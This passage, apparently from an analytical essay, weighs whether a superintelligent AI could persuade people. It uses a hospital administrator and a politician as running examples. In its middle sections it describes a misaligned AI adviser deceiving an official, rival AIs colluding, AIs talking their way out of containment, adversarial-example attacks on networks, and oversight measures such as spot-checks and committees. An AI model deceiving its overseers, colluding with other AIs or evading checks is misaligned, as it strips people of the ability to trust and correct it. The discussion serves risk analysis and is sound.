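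A more theoretical argument starts from inconsistent preferences. Suppose Pohl prefers supplier A to B because of price, B to C because of delivery times, and C to A because of service. Someone who controls which pair she considers next can lead her from any of the three to any other, and could charge her a small fee for each change. Believers infer that an AI able to see all of a person's inconsistencies could lead that person to choices far from their current ones. But Pohl may notice that her choices are repeating, and her firmest commitments may not be part of any such cycle.

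### The comparison with fooled neural networks

The boldest argument that a superintelligence could far exceed human persuasion compares people with artificial neural networks. A change to a photograph that is barely visible to people can make a network misidentify an animal it had recognised. If brains have similar weaknesses, some sequence of words or sounds might make someone perform a particular act they had no reason to perform.

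To find such an image, an attacker usually starts with the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Let *x* be the image, and let *L*(*x*) measure how wrong the network's answer is. Using the weights, the attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase *L*, and then changes every pixel by a tiny amount *ε* in the harmful direction:

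*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*L*(*x*)).

Each change alone has almost no effect, but an image may have a million pixels, and the effects add up. An attacker without the weights can often get a similar result by submitting a great many slightly different images and watching how the model's output changes.

Neither method works on Pohl. Nobody can measure the strengths of her synapses while she is at her desk, or try thousands of messages on her, because she would remember the earlier ones, become suspicious and stop reading. An email also can't contain a million invisible changes, since she can see every word.

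An image crafted to fool one network often fools another that learned from similar data, so a believer can reply that an AI might practise on a model of people in general and use the result on Pohl. This is the best version of the analogy, but it requires a model that resembles her brain in the relevant details, and present person models fall far short of that. The goal is also harder than making a network mislabel a picture, which takes only one wrong answer. A person who opens a door for an AI has to carry out a series of purposeful acts without stopping to ask why.

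Experiments on rats show that an outside signal can force a brain into a particular state. Researchers inserted proteins that made certain neurons sensitive to light, then triggered or suppressed seizures by shining light on the exposed brain. Using text to make a person take a specific action would be very different, because the researchers had direct physical access to the brain and a seizure is a breakdown of behaviour.

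Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence could persuade a human guard to release it. In role-played "AI-box" games, one person plays an AI and asks another, who plays the guard, to let it out. Some guards have given in and others have held out, but players have generally kept the transcripts private, so the games are weak evidence either way. Prisons may provide better evidence about persuaders of human ability. Inmates have strong reasons to talk their way out but generally can't, even though prison security is imperfect.

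### How much would be enough?

How persuasive a superintelligence could become matters less if a catastrophe needs only a small lead over humans. One argument that a small lead would be enough starts from the dictators of the twentieth century, some of whom had enough power, with only human abilities, to make whole countries build what they wanted. An AI with the same political ability could work through a human ally. It could advise several ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and concentrate on those who made progress.

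The heads of AI companies would be obvious early targets, because the companies' products reach hundreds of millions of people and write software that runs almost everywhere. Another part of the argument is that some users have already damaged their own lives under the influence of chatbots, so an AI could find its first followers without any new kind of persuasion.

Level 3 has sometimes been enough for one person to take over a state. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because most people with such ambitions fail, and those who succeeded relied on armed force and the collapse of earlier governments as well as speeches. Users who have lost touch with reality while talking to a chatbot are probably more vulnerable than average, and few of them hold positions that an AI would need.

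AIs might make up in numbers for what they lack in persuasive skill. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Caplan for 80,000 Hours, raised an argument from an earlier guest, Holden Karnofsky, that AIs no more capable than smart humans could still overwhelm people, because a person takes 15 to 20 years to become useful and a program can be copied almost at once. Applied to persuasion, this would mean a vast number of level 2 persuaders working toward a single aim. Caplan replied that machines already greatly outnumber him and do what their designers want. His confidence depends on people keeping control of the AIs' goals, and he did not dispute what so many persuaders could do.

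#### The trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, argues that a salesman is a poor model for a dangerous persuader. Its example is a busy politician whose AI has long given her good advice. The AI then falsely tells her that her longest-serving human adviser is secretly undermining her.

Over the following month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank's graphs make his past advice look bad, and constituents demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. Much of this comes from the same AI or passes through it. When she asks for the opposing case, it gives her the worst arguments available. She has learned to listen when it insists, because she once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill and emergency repairs then cost her state $40 million.

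Nothing here goes beyond level 3, and most of it needs only level 2. The lie is plausible, and she believes it for the same reason she believes the many true things the AI tells her. The post argues that politicians will have strong incentives to trust an adviser that is usually right, and that those who distrust it will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust it. It doesn't claim that such an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

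A reader's comment on the post mentions a British case that supports both sides. Officials justified banning Israeli fans from a football match partly by citing an earlier visit to Britain by the team, a visit that an AI had invented. The invented visit contributed to an official decision without any attempt to deceive. But the error came to light, and the local police chief apologised.

Another commenter compares AIs with human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their field or have political biases. These advisers have influence, but few people would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The reply in the discussion is that an AI would reach far more decision-makers than any human adviser. It would also summarise the documents those decision-makers read, so it could affect how they judge its advice.

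The critic then accepts that the temptation to defer to a sufficiently capable AI would be great, but objects to calling this persuasion. That seems right. The politician's story depends on her relying on one source for both the claims and the means of checking them. It doesn't require superpersuasion and would work with an AI that writes no better than her staff, so a low ceiling on persuasion would not refute it.

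### Rivals, checks and committees

The politician might have several AIs, one of which exposes the lie. Caplan similarly argued that an AI that helps hackers can also help defenders, and he sees no particular reason to expect the hackers to improve faster. The post on misaligned AIs answers that rival systems might collude or never see each other's work. Even if they disagreed openly, the politician could be left confused, or she might dismiss the lie as the sort of mistake AIs sometimes make.

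Governments can influence some of this in advance. The post recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies and report them convincingly. It also advises against giving the many copies of one AI a large memory shared across government, because the copies could use it to coordinate.

Checking a small share of an AI's claims would probably expose a long campaign of deception, though it would probably miss a plan that rests on one falsehood. Suppose the politician's staff verify 5% of the AI's factual claims, chosen at random, and always recognise a lie when they check it. The chance that *k* lies all escape is 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 95% for a single lie but only about 5% for 60 lies.

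The calculation assumes that the staff use sources the AI doesn't control, and that she stops trusting it once they find a lie. It also applies only to false statements. To catch an AI that misleads her by selecting true facts, the staff would have to look for what it left out.

Many important decisions need the agreement of several people. Suppose an AI needs three votes on a committee of five and has a 30% chance of persuading each member. If the members judge independently, it gets its majority only 16% of the time. If it has a 70% chance with each member, it succeeds 84% of the time. A committee therefore offers much less protection against a strong persuader than against a weak one.

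Much of the protection against a weak persuader disappears if the members rely on the same AI-written briefing, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all five always vote the same way, the weaker AI's chance of success rises from 16% to 30%, while the stronger AI's falls from 84% to 70%. An institution that relies on having many members to stop weak persuaders has to keep the members' sources of information separate.

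Persuasion also fades. In the 2026 experiments, most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had gone when the researchers asked again months later. This would be a serious problem for an AI that talked to each voter only once, a year before an election. It matters less for the politician's AI, because it talks to her every day and she may be unable to reverse what she has done by the time she has second thoughts.

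### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. The developers differ in how they have treated persuasion.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. On 15 April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead handle that risk through its Model Spec (a document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

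Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm;
- measurable, by tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new, so that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
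- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

The last criterion fits persuasion awkwardly, because harm done by changing minds usually builds up slowly and seems correctable at each stage. In the politician's story, each decision could fail to meet the criterion, even if together they led to something nobody could undo.

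Outside observers disagreed about the change. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who thought it was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. It also quoted an anonymous safety researcher who found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before a model is released and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical or biological attack. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk.

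In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's term for abilities it studies but does not yet track. Including persuasion had been one of the first version's strengths, because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

The 2026 experiments weakened the excuse that persuasion is hard to test, because they measured it precisely over thousands of conversations. But they measured opinions and small donations, and OpenAI's second criterion requires tests that track severe harm. Nobody has shown how well an effect on people's views of a policy predicts success in persuading an official who has a lot to lose.

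OpenAI's framework still covers related abilities. Its research category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving help or access. Another research category, on models that undermine their own safeguards, includes deception. The framework would therefore still cover an AI that talked its way past a guard as one step in a cyberattack.

Google DeepMind (2025) went in the opposite direction five months later by adding harmful manipulation to its own framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Because the definition includes changes made "over the course of interactions", it fits gradual influence better than OpenAI's fifth criterion does. But its emphasis on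 misuse makes it fit a person using a model for propaganda more easily than an AI pursuing its own aims.

OpenAI may change its safety framework again. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also says a new version is being prepared. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 framework when the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

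OpenAI now relies partly on its Model Spec to address persuasion, and it changed the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version includes human agency among its five core values and says models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The Spec's rules can restrain a model that follows them, and a ban on political campaigning can restrain customers. Neither offers much protection against the politician's adviser, which by assumption doesn't share its makers' aims.

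## How should a reader judge such a story?

The story of the politician and her AI adviser includes an absent colleague, a think tank's graphs and repairs that cost $40 million. Such details make a story easier to believe, but each one makes it less likely that events will happen exactly as described. Other habits of thought lead people to dismiss stories too quickly.

### Why detail convinces people

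Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 Canadian undergraduates about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

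Eighty-five percent chose the second statement. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. In symbols, *P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*B*). Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge how well Linda fits each description, and she fits "feminist" much better than "bank teller".

In another group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely when the other statement read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", a wording meant to prevent students from taking "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. The error also doesn't depend on a loose everyday sense of "probable". In a betting game that didn't use the word, 65% of the students playing for real money bet on a sequence of die rolls that contained a shorter sequence they could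 have chosen instead. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several courses in it still made the error about Linda.

Experts make the same mistake about world events. At a 1982 conference, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters, most of them professionals, how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. An invasion would be a good reason for a break, and people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are.

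The same thing can happen with Ingrid Pohl, the hospital administrator. "Pohl signs the contract" may seem less likely than "The AI learns that Pohl's mother is ill, gives her excellent medical advice, wins her trust and gets her to sign", because the longer version includes a reason. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, extends the warning to futurists, since each detail they add can make a prediction more plausible but less probable.

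Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability.

### Fiction treated as evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky talked about advanced AI, people often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Yudkowsky (2007) writes in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that they didn't believe the films, but treated them like historical cases from another planet.

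Yudkowsky once argued from fiction himself. In a discussion about whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about the abilities of someone who didn't exist.

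A forecaster can assign probabilities to many possible futures, but a novelist has to choose one. Novelists also choose futures that entertain. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that few films show humanity going extinct without warning, which might be more probable than a heroic victory over robots but would be less fun to watch.

Yudkowsky uses bits of evidence to explain how much someone assumes by asking "Will AI be like *The Matrix*?" Suppose that the film's future is one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely possibilities. Each bit of evidence rules out half of those remaining, so 98 bits leave only four. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this future, and someone who starts from the film hasn't gathered that evidence.

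A story can still show readers a possibility they had overlooked. CelestAI might make someone wonder whether a lonely person would follow a chatbot's advice, but only studies of real people and chatbots could answer that.

### A scenario that crowds out the others

People can give a story a low probability and still think about little else. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes how this happened to him. In his "god scenario", a superintelligence arrives suddenly, probably within a few decades, and has complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put its probability at "much less than 50%", but other possibilities, such as slow progress or continued human control, felt less real to him. Even a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection reminded him how powerless people might become.

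Some of the reasons Wulfsohn gives for focusing on the god scenario are not evidence about AI. He liked science fiction, valued intelligence highly and first read about the idea in an engaging blog post. His profession had also accustomed him to worrying about unlikely but serious threats. Doing research that made him think concretely about other scenarios helped him move away from this focus. A magazine report on AI also helped, although he disagreed with most of its arguments against the danger. He still considers the god scenario a real possibility that people should prepare for.

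This is one person's account, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the effect has distorted other people's decisions. A very harmful outcome may also deserve more attention than its probability alone warrants. But his experience is a reason for readers to work out at least one alternative in as much detail as the story that impressed them.

Repetition can also make a story seem more credible. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes that early speculations about superintelligence "acquired the weight of prophecy" because people repeated them so often. He argues that these stories serve the companies building AI, though he concedes that abstract reasoning about superintelligence has clarified questions of control. A company's interest in a story is a good reason to check the story's premises, but it doesn't make them false.

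### How people dismiss stories too easily

A sceptic may ask how an AI could possibly get Pohl's signature, fail to think of a method and conclude that there isn't one. How much this failure proves depends on how good the search was. Suppose the sceptic begins with a 50% credence that a workable method exists. If a team of experts would find an existing method 60% of the time and comes back with nothing, the credence should fall to

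(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29.

If a sceptic has thought for only five minutes, and had a 5% chance of finding a method if one exists, then failing to find one should lower the probability that a method exists only from 0.5 to 0.49. If the story is about a method that no human would think of, a failed human search is no evidence against it.

People may also look for the wrong kind of method. In the experiments, much of the AI's lead over champion debaters came from writing more and faster. A few years ago, someone wondering how a machine could beat them might have looked instead for deep insight into individual listeners.

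Another way to dismiss a story is to divide it into many steps, guess a modest probability for each and multiply them, which makes almost anything look unlikely. Pohl gets to work nearly every morning, but if a sceptic divides her journey into 20 steps and gives each a 95% chance of success, the result is only a 36% chance that she arrives. Most of the steps fail far less than 5% of the time, and when one does fail she can usually do something else, such as take the bus.

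The reader should also estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. An AI that can build an accurate model of Pohl is probably good at other things too, so it is more likely to find the right message than an AI we know nothing about.

A single chain of events also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. In Bostrom's takeover story, for example, the AI can try hacking if its guards refuse to help. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

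### "A superintelligence would find a way"

Believers can answer any objection by giving the AI another way to succeed. If Pohl ignores emails from strangers, the AI will write as someone she knows, and if the contract needs a second signature, it will persuade the second person as well. Believers could give these answers even if superintelligences couldn't persuade anyone, so the answers aren't evidence that they could.

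Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis *H* according to the rule

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence if *H* is true) / *P*(evidence if *H* is false).

If someone thinks each result is as likely if she is wrong as if she is right, the last fraction is 1, and no result can change her odds. Yudkowsky's essay describes a related mistake, arguing from imaginary evidence. In his example, a person claims that anyone who reached the rainbow's end would find gold there, and treats this imagined discovery as proof. Similarly, a believer can't use a superintelligence's imagined success with Pohl as evidence that it would succeed.

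The claim may still be true. To make it testable, its proponent has to specify:

- the outcome and a deadline;
- the data, computation and contact with the person that the system will have;
- an obstacle that would defeat it;
- what weaker systems should already be able to do if the claim is right.

The last item matters most, because nobody can test a superintelligence yet. A proponent might predict that each new generation of AI models will persuade more administrators to accept a mock contract that they have good reasons to refuse. If three generations in a row each persuade 2% of them, the claim has lost support. The proponent may reply that persuasive ability will jump at some higher level of intelligence, but then she can't use the steady improvement of existing systems as evidence.

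The sceptics' reply that something would always go wrong is equally empty. They too should say what an AI would have to achieve to change their minds.

### Pascal's mugging

Some arguments make a story's probability seem almost irrelevant because the possible harm is so large. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a conversation between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal a vast number of extra happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion.

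The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10<sup>18</sup>, so the expected gain is

10<sup>−16</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup> − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal finds no flaw in the calculation and hands over his wallet. In Yudkowsky's original version of the puzzle, the mugger threatens enormous harm instead of making a promise. A storyteller can use the same method with human extinction by describing a larger loss whenever a listener doubts the probability.

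One reply is that a promise can become less credible as it grows. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) notes that Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way early in the conversation. Pascal gives the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of paying back 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of paying back 20,000. If *p*(*N*) is the chance of receiving *N* days, the expected gain is *N* × *p*(*N*) − 1. When *p*(*N*) falls faster than 1/*N*, naming a larger number makes the offer worse. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty of this kind, and Yudkowsky objected that it might penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously.

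Pascal is also vulnerable because he puts no limit on how much extra happy days can be worth. If no reward could be worth more to him than a million happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most 10<sup>−10</sup> days, and he would keep his wallet. But someone who applied such a limit to saving lives would see hardly any difference between saving a very large number of people and saving a thousand times as many.

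Pascal might also allow for the possibility that he has misjudged his expected utilities, as a friend advises him to do in Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. This is sensible advice, since nobody has practice telling a chance of one in 10 quadrillion from one in 10 quintillion.

Not every argument about an unlikely catastrophe is a mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, where one person also has a small chance of affecting a large outcome. But the boundary isn't always clear. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint and argues for it using realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future, without appealing to magic.

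Readers can protect themselves by estimating how likely a story is before considering how bad its ending would be. A story with a 6% chance of coming true deserves attention even if the harm would not be enormous. At 10<sup>−16</sup>, the argument depends entirely on the size of the harm, and the replies to the mugger apply.

### The missing background

In 1988 the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes complained that thought experiments about personal identity leave most of their worlds undescribed. One of her examples was a world where people split in two. She asked how often they split, whether anyone can predict it, how marriage works and how universities cope when they double in size every few days.

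*Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) explains why these questions mattered to Wilkes. A scientist tests the effect of one factor by keeping everything else constant. If a story doesn't describe its background, readers fill it in differently, and nobody can tell whether their conclusions come from the change in the story or from what they imagined. She also posed a dilemma. In the world as we know it, biology rules out the splitting, and in a completely different world, we wouldn't know what to say about anything.

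Stories about superintelligence invite the same complaint. A reader who imagines today's hospital with one superintelligence added may be imagining a combination that will never exist. If such a system exists, Pohl's hospital may also have its own AI that checks contracts, and may not employ a human administrator to sign them. People may also have stopped trusting messages they can't verify.

Beck (2014), in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, replies that philosophers want to know how we apply our own concepts to a strange case, not how the people living in it would talk. He adds that a thought experiment can refute a theory even if it can't prove one. For example, if a theory says that a person can't survive without her body, one imagined case in which we would say she has survived without it is a counterexample. Beck (2016), in *Reconsidering a transplant*, limits this defence to cases whose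 brief descriptions don't hide a deep impossibility.

*Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* defends Wilkes against part of this reply, because even a refutation has to isolate the factor it tests. Its own view is that a thought experiment is as good as its analogy with the real world. We can say little about a Martian that splits like an amoeba, because we don't know whether it resembles a person in any way. A story about brain transplants in a near-future society much like ours is more informative.

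The complaint is more serious when a story is used as a forecast than when it is used to test a principle. Newcomb's problem tests a principle of choice, so it doesn't matter what kind of economy the player lives in. But a forecast about Pohl is a claim about a whole world, so anything missing from the description could change the answer.

### A procedure

These steps help a reader avoid both kinds of error:

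1. **Identify the story's use.** A test of a principle needs only coherence, so a reader can check it for contradictions and ignore the probabilities. A forecast needs every step below.
2. **List the premises.** Include the ones that the author takes for granted, such as the absence of rival AIs.
3. **Replace each "unlimited" with a number.** Say how many messages the system has read, how many replies it can try out and how long it can talk to the person.
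4. **Weaken one premise at a time.** This shows which ones are essential.
5. **Look for other routes to the same outcome.** Some may not involve persuasion at all.
6. **Name evidence that would change the estimate.** If nothing would, the estimate isn't based on evidence.

Suppose someone claims that if a superintelligence wanted Pohl's signature, she would probably sign within a year, although she now has good reasons to refuse. To judge this forecast, the reader replaces vague descriptions of the superintelligence with specific ones. "It knows everything about her" becomes "it has 5 million words of her messages", "it can work out the perfect thing to say" becomes "it can compare a million drafts before each email", and "it talks to her" becomes "it can send ten emails and make one phone call".

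The reader then gives each premise a probability. The figures here are only illustrative, and each assumes that the premises above it hold.

| Premise | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| The system has ten years of Pohl's messages | 0.8 |
| It builds a person model that can tell which messages would move her | 0.5 |
| Its search finds a message that would get her to sign | 0.5 |
| The message reaches her from a sender she trusts, and nobody stops her from signing | 0.3 |

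The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06.

On these figures, the claim that she would probably sign is wrong, even though none of the premises is far-fetched.

Pohl might also sign because her usual supplier has gone bankrupt and the hospital needs deliveries. The system would then need only an offer on the table. If this second route has a probability of 0.1 and is independent of the first, the chance that at least one succeeds is

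1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.154,

or about 0.15. The routes may not be fully independent, since a bankruptcy would also make Pohl easier to persuade. But however they are related, the total must lie between 0.10 and 0.16.

Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Figure changed | Total if halved | Total if 0.1 higher | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (0.8) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
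| Person model (0.5) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Search (0.5) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Channel (0.3) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Second route (0.1) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1 |

The figures in the chain are multiplied together, so halving any one of them has the same effect. The channel has the lowest figure and therefore the most room to rise, so a perfect channel would help the system more than a perfect person model. The second route matters most, because adding 0.1 to its figure would raise the total more than setting the figure for her data, the person model or the search to 1.

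The result of 0.06 is much less certain than it looks. A more optimistic reader might choose 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 for the chain and get 0.35, while a more pessimistic one might choose 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 and get 0.0024. Neither set of guesses is absurd, yet the first result is 144 times the second. The exercise is more useful for showing where two people disagree than for producing a single number.

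Whether a premise is essential depends on the conclusion. Suppose the hospital will require a second signature if the risk is above 5%. On the first route alone, all four premises are essential, because halving the probability of any one lowers the risk from 6% to 3%. With the second route included, none of them is essential, because the total risk can't fall below 10%.

All of these figures also hold only if a superintelligence exists and wants the contract. Someone who gives that a 20% chance should multiply the total by 0.2, which gives about 0.03.

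The last step is to decide what evidence would change the estimate. Researchers could test whether person models built from messages predict how administrators respond to new kinds of offer. Suppose a system would pass the test 80% of the time if such models are good enough and 20% of the time if they are not. A pass would raise the probability that the models are good enough from 0.5 to 0.8, and the total from 0.15 to 0.19. A failure would lower the first to 0.2 and the second to 0.12.

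Records of how often hospital suppliers go bankrupt would probably be cheaper to obtain and could matter more. If they showed that the second route had a 2% chance, the total would fall to 0.08, while a 20% chance would raise it to 0.25.
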